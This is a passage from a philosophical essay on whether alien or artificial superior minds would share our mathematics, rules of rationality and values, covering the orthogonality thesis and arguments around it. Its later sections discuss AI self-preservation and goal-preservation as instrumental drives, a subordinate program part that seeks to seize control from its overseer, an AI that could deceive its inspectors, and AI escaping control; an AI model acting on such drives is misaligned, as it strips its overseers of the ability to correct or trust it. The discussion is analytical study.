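The psychologist Louis Narens was more doubtful about arithmetic. In *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, he complained that people who call a concept universal usually just can't imagine doing without it. He proposed testing such claims by looking for a system of thought that serves the same purpose without the concept.

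His example is the algebra of the real numbers, with addition, multiplication, "less than", 0, 1 and the usual logical words. You can do any particular sum in it, such as proving that 2 × 3 = 6, where 2 is short for 1 + 1 and so on. But no formula in this algebra picks out exactly the whole numbers. Tarski found a procedure that decides whether any sentence of the algebra is true. If the algebra could define the whole numbers, it would contain ordinary arithmetic, for which no such procedure exists. So aliens who thought in this algebra could do all the sums needed to build a radio telescope without having the concept of a prime number.

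Narens suspected that humans formed the general idea of a whole number because we can reflect on the grammar of our own languages, which aliens might never do. But a civilisation that programmed computers would need to know that a loop works however many times it runs, which means reasoning about all the whole numbers. His doubt that aliens would have this idea is therefore more convincing if they have radio but no software, and it hardly applies to artificial minds.

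He had more confidence in geometry. Anyone who builds spacecraft has to move rigid objects and know what stays the same when they move. If you hold one point of a rigid object still and turn the object in every direction, any other point on it traces a sphere. A species without eyes could understand a sphere this way.

Graham's list of candidates is looser because he meant it as a target for philosophers, and thought they should include any idea that could plausibly matter to aliens. Besides Occam's razor and controlled experiments, he suggested that aliens would know that practice improves skill. He wouldn't bet either way on whether they would understand justice. The example of practice may fail Narens's test, since a mind that could copy a skill from another mind in a second might never have practised anything.

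Even if aliens had all these concepts, they might not notice that we had them. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, imagine a superior species that sees us roughly as we see fish and doesn't recognize our equations as the work of intelligent beings. They grant that there are strong arguments for similar problem-solving mechanisms in every intelligence, but point out that a more developed intelligence needn't understand a less developed one. That's true as a matter of logic, but aliens who used mathematics themselves would attribute a list of correct theorems from us to chance only if they had very little curiosity.

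### A storm that computes

All powerful computers can in principle do the same computations, which might seem to offer a shorter route to convergence. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram accepts an even stronger claim but draws a discouraging conclusion. His proposed Principle of Computational Equivalence says that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any others, including those in a human brain.

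If Wolfram is right, the swirling patterns in a planet's atmosphere are as sophisticated as we are. He is willing to call the weather an alien intelligence, though we can't ask it for its reasons. He thinks translation between any two such systems is possible in principle, but that they may be too different for it to work in practice. The human idea of excitement might correspond to something in a dog, but it's not clear what it would correspond to in the weather.

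The principle is a conjecture. Minsky would also have refused to call a storm intelligent, because storms don't seem to solve the kinds of problems that need intelligence. But Wolfram's example doesn't depend on the storm being a mind. If two systems can have equal computing power but nothing to communicate about, computing power alone doesn't make minds commensurable. They would at least need beliefs and aims, which raises the question of what rules anything with beliefs and aims must follow.

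### Rules for belief

Suppose an agent has a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. It regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

Bookmakers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and sets out the general theorem that if an agent's betting odds break the axioms of probability, someone can construct a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse, that if an agent's odds obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those odds can guarantee the agent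 a loss.

Many philosophers conclude that any rational agent's credences must obey the probability axioms. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that the incoherent agent could also profit. If it *sold* the two tickets at the same prices, it would take in $1.20 and pay out $1. This doesn't justify incoherence, because an agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would also gladly sell the pair for $1.20, but would refuse to buy it at that price. It is harder to answer the objection that an agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The axioms also require complete confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet, which no finite mind can manage.

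So the theorem gives minds with beliefs a reason to keep their credences roughly coherent, and gives us a kind of error we could point out to them. But it barely constrains the credences themselves. An agent that is 99% sure the sun won't rise tomorrow, and 1% sure it will, is coherent.

### Rules for preference

The usual theory of instrumental rationality is that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this from four axioms about preferences between lotteries.

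- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

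If an agent satisfies all four, we can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. For example, suppose it likes A best and C least, and is indifferent between B and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. If we give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, then B has a utility of 0.8. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

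Not everyone agrees that rational agents must satisfy the axioms. The argument for transitivity is good, since an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping forever. Independence is less secure, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 with choices like these. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.11*u*($1m) to be greater than 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires it to be less. Yet these people can sensibly explain that they care about certainty as well as averages.

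The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such aversion to risk among four challenges to the theory. The others are infinite value, imprecise probabilities, and goods that an agent can't rank against each other, which would violate completeness.

This dispute weakens the case for convergence on a single rule, but barely weakens the case for commensurability, since we understand the rival rules well enough to write them down. A bigger problem is that the axioms rule out so little. If "having A after giving up C" counts as a different outcome from "having A", even the agent that keeps trading in a circle may be consistent. The axioms also apply equally to an agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to arrange moons in rings. The orthogonality thesis is the general form of this point.

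### Agreement and where it starts

The economist Robert Aumann found a much more striking result in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976). Suppose two agents began with the same prior, meaning the same credences before either had any evidence, and each updated correctly on evidence of its own. If their present credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. (Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows, and so on without end.)

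A small case makes the result seem less mysterious. A prize is in one of four boxes, and a human and a machine both consider each box equally likely. They are judging the claim that the prize is in box 1 or box 4. A referee tells the human whether it's in the first two boxes or the last two, and tells the machine whether it's in box 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other received. The prize is actually in box 1.

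The human, who knows the prize is in box 1 or 2, announces a credence of 1/2. The machine, which knows only that it isn't in box 4, announces 1/3. The human learns nothing new and says 1/2 again. The machine can now infer that the prize is in box 1 or 2, because a human who had been told "3 or 4" would have used the machine's 1/3 to rule out box 4 and dropped to 0. The machine therefore moves to 1/2 as well. They now agree, though neither has revealed its clue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later showed that such conversations needn't be long, even when the agents know a great deal.

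This agreement depends on the common prior. If the machine had started out thinking box 1 nine times as likely as box 2, it would have ended at 9/10 and the human at 1/2, with no evidence left to share. There is no good reason to expect minds with different origins to start with the same prior. Aumann's agents must also know what kinds of evidence the other could have and trust each other to reason correctly, so they are already commensurable. His theorem shows what such minds could achieve without establishing whether a superior mind would be one of them.

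Perhaps, then, rationality itself supplies a prior. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one that makes Occam's razor exact. It halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Write *K*_U(*x*) for the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer U print *x*. The length depends on the computer, but only up to a point, since

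|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

for every *x*. This is the invariance theorem. It holds because V can run any program written for U once it has an interpreter, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program. The constant *c* is the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed, one in each direction.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that switching computers changes the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes in predicting a computable sequence by only a constant. The choice of computer therefore doesn't matter in the long run, though its effect can last a very long time.

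Suppose that we and an alien are watching a star and have two hypotheses about it, A and B. On our computer A takes 100 bits and B takes 1,100, and on the alien's the lengths are reversed. We therefore begin with odds of 2^1000 to 1 in favour of A, and the alien begins with the same odds in favour of B. B is true, and each night's observation is twice as likely under B as under A. We would need 1,000 nights, nearly three years, to consider B as likely as A. If the gap between the hypotheses were a million bits, the length of an interpreter smaller than most photographs on a phone, we would need about 2,700 years. Both sides would have the same evidence throughout and would be using Occam's razor correctly, each with its own measure of simplicity.

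We could still understand this disagreement completely. Each side could work out what the other's prior implied and when the other would change its mind.

The argument for convergence is weaker for agents that act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter show that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, a model of an agent with infinite computing power. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never get another reward if it departs from some fixed policy, such as sitting still. AIXI then follows that policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and because it never tries anything else, it never learns that its belief was false. Another AIXI with a different universal computer might explore the galaxy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that deliberate exploration can alleviate the problem, but someone has to add it to the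 agent.

Minsky's difficulty about formats has no purely mathematical solution so far. The obvious remedy would be to find a single natural computer for measuring simplicity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring the computer to be easy to simulate on some reference machine, but concludes that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

### One world and different budgets

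Shared physics may do more than mathematics to make different minds' priors converge. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the first of several "no free lunch" theorems, some of them with William Macready. If all possible problems are equally likely, every learner does equally well, on average, on the cases it hasn't seen.

A lamp has been on for ten days, and a learner has to predict whether it will be on or off on each of the next three. There are eight possible sequences. Across all eight, a learner that always predicts "on" gets 12 of its 24 predictions right, and so does one that always predicts "off" or one that uses a cleverer method.

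We only have to cope with our own world, where lamps that have been on for ten days tend to stay on. A learner succeeds here because its assumptions suit this world, so an alien that succeeds here must have suitable assumptions too. This is a good reason to expect some convergence, including on what counts as simple. But many different sets of assumptions can suit the same world, as the bee and the bat show. A mind that spent its life predicting share prices, or the behaviour of single atoms, might have little use for our idea of a solid object.

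Minds also differ in what they can afford to compute. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis to take account of this, and set it out in a 2020 article of that name. A mind should use the procedure *h* with the highest value of

E[*u*(*h*)] − cost(*h*),

the expected utility of the result minus the cost of the computing. This is the formal counterpart of the argument from finitude, and gives one precise meaning to the demand that a mind ignore most of its options well (Vervaeke's relevance realization).

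Suppose that for some decision a guess is worth 60 points with no deduction for computing, a rule of thumb is worth 80 with a deduction of 5, and a full search is worth 90 with a deduction of 40. The net values are 60, 75 and 50, so the rule of thumb is best. For a mind whose deductions are a hundred times smaller, the net values are 60, 79.95 and 89.6, so it should do the full search. Different computing budgets therefore yield different rules for thinking, although the same formula selects them.

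Lieder and Griffiths have used the idea to explain why people's estimates stay too close to an irrelevant starting number. Adjusting further takes effort, and at some point the effort outweighs the gain in accuracy. A mind that could compute with less effort should adjust for longer, so this human bias is probably not universal. But a superior mind that knew how slowly we think could understand why we have the bias, and we can understand why that mind wouldn't.

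A mind could not apply the formula directly to every decision, because working out the best procedure also uses some of its limited resources. Evolution, training or habit has to do most of the selecting in advance. Two minds could therefore both reason nearly as well as their resources allow without either being able to explain why it reasons as it does.

### Rival logics and rival decision theories

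All of these results take logic for granted, but logicians disagree about which rules of logic are correct. Intuitionists reject the law that every statement is either true or false, and accept "P or not-P" only when someone can prove one or the other. They therefore reject some classical proofs, such as this one that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it's irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so that is an example. Intuitionists object that the proof doesn't show which example is right.

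The dispute carries over to betting. Suppose an agent will pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if someone proves a conjecture, and 30 cents for one that pays $1 if someone refutes it. Credences of 0.4 and 0.3 in a statement and its negation are incoherent by the classical rules. But neither ticket pays if the conjecture is never settled, so an agent that values the pair at 70 cents isn't exposed to a sure loss. The axioms of probability require full confidence in logical truths, so which credences are coherent depends on which logic the agent uses.

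Logicians who accept rival logics can still understand one another, however. In 1933 Kurt Gödel showed how to translate every classical proof in arithmetic into one that an intuitionist accepts, mainly by inserting pairs of negations. The philosopher Graham Priest, who holds that some contradictions are true, defends that view in ordinary arguments that his opponents can follow and criticise. We know of no reasoner whose logic has nothing in common with ours, and Davidson would doubt that we could recognise one.

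Decision theory has a similar split, over a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. Two boxes are in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1 million if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, or nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already made its prediction.

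Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence about what's in the opaque box, so they recommend taking only that box. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever is there, you will be $1,000 richer than if you had taken only that box. Both groups maximise expected utility but disagree about which probabilities to use. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

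Human philosophers have argued over causal and evidential decision theory for fifty years without settling the question, so we shouldn't assume that every superior mind has settled it, or settled it in the same way. People on each side can still state the other's argument well, so the split matters less for mutual understanding than for practical dealings, where one kind of agent might keep a bargain that the other would break. For instance, an evidential decision theorist may cooperate with an exact copy of itself because its own choice is evidence of the copy's, while a causal decision theorist wouldn't count that evidence as a reason to cooperate.

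### What a conversation could start from

Suppose a superior mind keeps its credences coherent, has fairly consistent preferences, prefers simple hypotheses by some measure, and economises on computing. We would still have to find out what its signals mean before we could converse with it.

The computer scientist Madhu Sudan and his colleagues have studied how two parties can communicate without a common language. Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* gives the example of a tourist asking for directions in a city where he doesn't know the language. He can try one interpretation of the directions after another until one gets him to his destination, provided he can tell when he has arrived. Otherwise he can't detect a misunderstanding. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) argues more generally that this kind of communication is feasible when the two parties' goals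 are compatible and each can verify whether its own has been met.

Sudan knows of no universally efficient way to correct errors in this setting. If the local people use three words for three instructions, there are only 6 ways to match them. With ten words and ten meanings there are 3,628,800, and trying them all at one a minute would take almost seven years. According to the survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), the theory can so far guide only very simple systems, such as a server communicating with a printer.

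Still, it applies well to some dealings with a superior mind. *Universal Semantic Communication I* describes a weak player that wants a powerful one to answer hard computational problems, though they share no language. If the powerful player is helpful enough, the weak one can succeed because it can check the answers by asking more questions. Our position with the mind that sent us proofs is similar.

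Different priors would slow conversation but not prevent it. Sudan and his colleagues found that if two parties share a source of random numbers and their probabilities for any message never differ by more than a factor of 2^Δ, they can communicate using roughly 2Δ extra bits per message. A factor of at most 8 would add about 6 bits. A gap of 1,000 bits, as in the example of the star, would add about 2,000 bits, which is only a few lines of text.

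We could therefore hope to exchange mathematics, measurements and predictions with a superior mind, and each side could catch some of the other's mistakes. If it wanted something from us, we could probably trade. But we could not infer from these rules what it wanted or what its experience was like, and Minsky's condition that the aliens be willing to cooperate would still apply. The mind that rearranges moons might satisfy every axiom above. We could try to ask it to leave our moon alone, but we wouldn't know whether it had understood until it chose its next moon. If it chose one every ten years, testing even the tourist's six interpretations could take sixty years.

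## Whether shared rationality brings shared values

A mind could keep its beliefs and preferences perfectly coherent and still want only to arrange moons in rings. Many people find this hard to accept because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that the rings were pointless, or that killing people to make them was wrong, and would stop.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that shared rationality need not bring shared values. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the "orthogonality thesis", which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He imagines an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thinks engineers would find it easier to build such a mind than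 one with human values.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He deliberately makes no claims about rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit considered the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still plan superbly.

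The example is imperfect because Parfit's man does care about pain on a Tuesday once Tuesday comes. On Monday he would pay to swap Wednesday's pinprick for Tuesday's agony, and on Tuesday he would pay far more to swap back. A good planner would try to resolve this conflict, but a mind that wanted as many rings as possible every day wouldn't have it.

The orthogonality thesis draws partly on David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn everything about goodness without wanting any of it. Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose the belief that cruelty is wrong does motivate whoever holds it. A very intelligent mind might have a stronger opposing desire, or might never form the belief. It might even have nothing resembling beliefs and desires, though we would then have great trouble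 interpreting it.

### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly, and his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong tried to make a fuller case in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong first admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. A mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a mind that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He sets such goals aside and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

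He first argues that efficient machines could exist for most goals. AIXI will pursue whatever reward it is given. Nobody could build it, since it needs infinite computing power, but we can imagine a similar agent designing the best machine for its goal that could exist in our world. If the design would work, the machine is possible even though its designer isn't. Someone who denies this must say that for some goal, no efficient machine could exist. A human society that badly wanted to build one would then have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. That is very hard to believe of rings, sand or most other goals.

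Next, Armstrong argues that if people can build AI of human ability, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Humans want many different things, and an exact digital copy of someone's brain would presumably want what that person wants. People also pursue all sorts of things as means to other ends. Someone held at gunpoint would put their full ability into filling in forms or walking dogs, without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one program, where a simple part measures progress towards the goal and punishes a capable part that wants to avoid punishment.

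This argument is less convincing than his first step, because a prisoner working at gunpoint doesn't want what the gunman wants, and a clever one will look for a way to get the gun. Armstrong thinks that if the capable part were anything like a human, it would quickly adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. But his other routes to strange goals don't depend on this one.

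The last step extends the result to superhuman AI. Armstrong distinguishes the claim that some goals are out of reach for any superintelligence that humans design from the much stronger claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. Anyone who expects superior minds to be moral because they are superior needs something like the stronger claim. He thinks the stronger claim sounds plausible only when people phrase it in terms of "rational beings" and "morality", and sounds absurd when rephrased as the claim that all extremely efficient algorithms would perform the same task. He also points out that the convergence would have to happen even if the designers knew about it and tried everything they could to prevent it.

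His best argument here uses an "oracle", a superhuman system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose a machine of roughly human ability wants rings of rubble. It asks the oracle how many rings each of three plans would produce in a century. The oracle answers 12, 40 and 3, so the machine carries out the second plan. Together they make rings with superhuman skill, although the oracle may have no interest in rings. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would refuse to help.

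Armstrong concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for the machines we could actually build, but they do make it very likely that a superior mind need not have good ends. Superior minds could still tend to have them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis cautiously, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. This version allows for a tendency toward good ends, but if the tendency came from designers who wanted good machines, intelligence would explain little of it.

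Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by counting. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* considers all the minds whose specifications fit in a trillion bits. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 such specifications, and each is a chance for a claim about all those minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one of them has a certain feature to be true.

The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because a large number of cases makes an exception likely only if nothing rules exceptions out. There are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, for example, and none of them is prime. Philosophers who think that reason requires morality believe that something rules out exceptions among minds too. Yudkowsky's other warning is more useful. He says people predict what every mind would do by imagining themselves in its place, as if a ghost inside the machine could read the program and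 reject it.

### Bargaining with a mind that shares none of our ends

Bostrom's thesis is compatible with a good deal of commensurability. Planning well takes much the same skill whatever the goal, so if we knew what a strange mind wanted, we could often see why it acted as it did. Even if we didn't know, Bostrom thinks we could predict some of its behaviour, because certain things are useful for almost any goal. A mind that wants rings has reason to stay in existence and to go on wanting rings, since there will probably be fewer rings if it stops doing either.

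He also describes a case in which such a mind might change its own goals. If nobody trusted it to keep its promises, it would miss out on useful deals, so it might make keeping them a final goal and let others inspect it to confirm the change. It would then share one of our values, though it would have adopted that value for the sake of the rings. This would help us only if we understood its workings well enough to inspect it, since otherwise it could deceive us.

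Without some change of that kind, a mind would cooperate only as long as it benefited from cooperating. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served a purpose. *Alien Axiology*, a forum essay, argues that cooperation would nearly always be beneficial, because in an infinite universe there will always be someone more intelligent, and a species that exploits weaker ones invites a stronger one to do the same to it.

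Suppose a superior species would gain 10 points by conquering us, but might later lose 1,000 if a stronger species punished it. Conquest is then a bad bet if the chance of punishment is more than 1%. But the stronger species would have to find out about the conquest, and would have to punish conquerors while sparing everyone else. The essay gives little reason to expect either. A mind that believed it was the strongest in its part of the universe could ignore the argument.

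We might therefore be able to check such a mind's proofs, follow its plans and negotiate trades with it without sharing any of its final goals. Even if we understood each other this well, we would still have to watch it very carefully.

### Whether moral knowledge would motivate

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks experience counts against the orthogonality thesis. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes him as saying that anyone who accepts it in practice can't regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung 2024) reports his observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany.

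Armstrong's list of scientists is evidence against the idea that shared rationality brings shared values. It includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics and a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological experiments on prisoners. Many of the scientists who opposed the Nazis were Jewish or had Jewish friends and colleagues, so they didn't need exceptional moral insight to do so. Education may well improve people, but nearly everyone who goes to school already cares about somebody. Learning that slaves suffer as we do changes how people act because they care about suffering, so it needn't change how a mind without that concern acts.

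Some philosophers think reason could lead us to care about others as well as to know the facts. Parfit believed that some truths about what we have reason to do don't depend on our desires, and that we can discover them by thinking, much as we discover mathematical truths. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended a similar view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They took from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick the principle that one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the equal good of any other.

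De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains many of our moral beliefs, whether or not they are true, such as the belief that we owe more to our relatives than to strangers. It doesn't easily explain belief in Sidgwick's principle, because caring equally about strangers wouldn't have helped our ancestors spread their genes. They conclude that we know the principle by reason. If so, extraterrestrials with a completely different history could discover it too, just as they could discover that there is no largest prime.

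This argument is attractive, but the belief has other possible explanations. People might have gradually extended a sympathy that evolved for relatives, with the help of trade, travel and religion. Philosophers also can't check the principle line by line as mathematicians check a proof, and many thoughtful people reject it.

A superior mind that discovered moral truths might not share our values. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if morality is objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow objective values regardless of what its designers want. If we were badly wrong about how to treat animals, for example, such a mind would be morally better than we are, and we might dislike the consequences.

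Another question is whether a mind that knew the moral truth would act on it. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. They mean a general intelligence like ours, only greater, when they say that AI could escape our control, but skill at reaching a given goal when they say that it could have any goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds, so we would expect a mind with far greater general intelligence to be able to do so too.

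Dung replies that a mind could have this ability and never want to use it. A superintelligence that wants to make paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics and still have no motive to follow them, because changing its goal would produce fewer paperclips. People do revise their final goals, so he has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, but hunger strikers seem to be a counterexample. He is more convincing when he says that humans and machines may differ here, because engineers often set a machine's goals separately from its reasoning ability.

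The mathematician Olle Häggström has set out how moral knowledge might lead to moral motivation. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The third premise is a strong form of moral internalism. In the 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

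Dung answers this very well. Internalists know that a person can talk expertly about morality and be completely unmoved by it. They say that such a person is only using the words, not making real moral judgements. A superintelligence that announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone would therefore be no problem for internalism, because internalists would say it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong.

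### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Immanuel Kant tried to base morality on reason in another way. He held that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures* that Kant used "humanity" to mean our rational nature. The rule would therefore protect rational machines and extraterrestrials, and they would have to follow it too.

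In *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to something like Kant's rule. Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. A reflective being can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. It answers by appealing to some idea of who it is, such as a parent, a scientist or a citizen.
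3. It could give up any one of these roles, but it needs some such idea of itself, because it is a reflective being and can't act without reasons.
4. So if it acts at all, it must value its own humanity, which is the source of its reasons.
5. Reasons are public, in the way that the meanings of words are, so it must also value the humanity of others.

A passage that Philosophy News reprints ends with her conclusion: "Enlightenment morality is true."

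Step 4 seems to rely on the doubtful rule that whatever makes all value possible must itself be valuable. Nobody could hear music without air, but it doesn't follow that air is valuable for its own sake. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says she no longer needs the rule. She argues that to value people is to confer value on the objects of their interests or choices, so someone who treats her own choices as worth pursuing already values herself. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't yet show that someone who values herself must also value others.

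Step 5 has to do that, and it matters a great deal here because it would connect mutual understanding to shared values. If you couldn't understand another mind's reasons without treating them as reasons for yourself, minds that understood each other would automatically have some values in common. Korsgaard points out that when someone calls your name, you can't hear it as mere noise. The caller has given you a reason to stop, even if you decide to walk on.

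Someone can understand another person's reason without sharing it. A general who learns that the enemy is short of water understands that they have a reason to reach the river, but he takes this as a reason to block the road. Ben-Moshe notes in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public. He defends a qualified version of her conclusion by drawing on Adam Smith, who based morality on feelings such as sympathy. This defense may work for human beings, but it would not apply to a mind without such feelings.

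Alan Gewirth made a related argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency then requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. The ring-making mind could reject the first step, from needing something to claiming a right to it. It needs energy and will take it, but it never has to claim that anyone is obliged to let it do so.

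Constitutivist theories derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Enoch (2006) raised a famous objection to them in *Agency, shmagency*, using the idea of a "shmagent", which lacks whatever features the theory says an agent must have but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. If you tell a shmagent that it can't count as an agent unless it values humanity, it can answer that it is happy to be a shmagent. Similarly, a person who doesn't care about checkmate may not really be playing chess, but that alone gives him no reason to start caring.

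Some constitutivists reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can opt out of it. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one, since asking for reasons is part of what agents do. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents binding reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

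These replies may rescue constitutivism as a theory of what agents ought to do, but they don't help us predict what a powerful machine will do, because the machine might be a shmagent. If it can plan, build and fight better than we can, it makes little practical difference whether philosophers would call it an agent. Davidson's survival robot raised the same difficulty for his argument about thought.

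### Grasping what others feel

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce focuses on subjective experience instead of reasons. He accepts that sociopaths can score well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer, and not care. But he thinks they lack some knowledge, because they know that the pain exists without grasping what it is like, and what it is like is an objective fact about the world. A mind with what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence would have this knowledge.

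Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which someone who sees you cut yourself is liable to feel pain too. He imagines a perfected form of this, in a mind that felt everyone's pains as its own and could no more wantonly hurt you than hurt itself. If he is right, this would explain why compassion grows with insight, a link Vervaeke inferred mainly from the history of sages.

Pearce acknowledges limits to his argument. He says that an insentient machine could have any goal, including filling the universe with misery, since it wouldn't know what misery was. He thinks that today's kind of digital computer can never be conscious in any significant way, because he believes the unity of experience depends on quantum effects in the brain, a view he admits isn't mainstream. By his own account, then, the sort of superior mind that most worries people needn't be benevolent. He also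 doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want human beings, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", to continue to exist in their present form.

Even a sentient mind can feel someone's pain without helping him. You can stop a pain that you feel through someone else by curing him, looking away or killing him painlessly. Some people with brain damage report that they feel pain but don't mind it, a condition called pain asymbolia. Pearce could say that they no longer grasp what is bad about the pain, but then he would be counting concern as part of the knowledge, and the knowledge would bring concern by definition.

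The "superwisdom" thesis, which appeared online in 2025, makes a bolder claim. It starts from the premise that a system can improve itself only if it can tell better from worse. According to the thesis, the same skill in recognising patterns reveals elegance in equations, efficiency in honeycombs and moral value in people, so a superintelligence would see that humans are objectively valuable and would preserve us.

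Critics on the forum where it appeared objected that recognising elegance is different from valuing it for its own sake. Simple equations are useful to a physicist with any goal. Similarly, any competent engineer could discover that a honeycomb's hexagonal cells need about 7% less wall than square cells of the same area, but this is just as useful for storing poison as for storing honey. A shape or a mind can be the best one for a purpose even if the purpose isn't good.

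*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more carefully that intelligence and values are inseparable. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. That seems right, and it is a fair criticism of the view that intelligence is neutral until it is given a goal. But a bee and a bat need different things, so we can infer that an evolved mind will value something, but we still have to find out what.

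### The dilemma over wisdom

Wisdom might seem to link reason to good ends. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve any aim, good or bad, and held that nobody could have it without being a good person. Many people would agree that a brilliant poisoner isn't wise.

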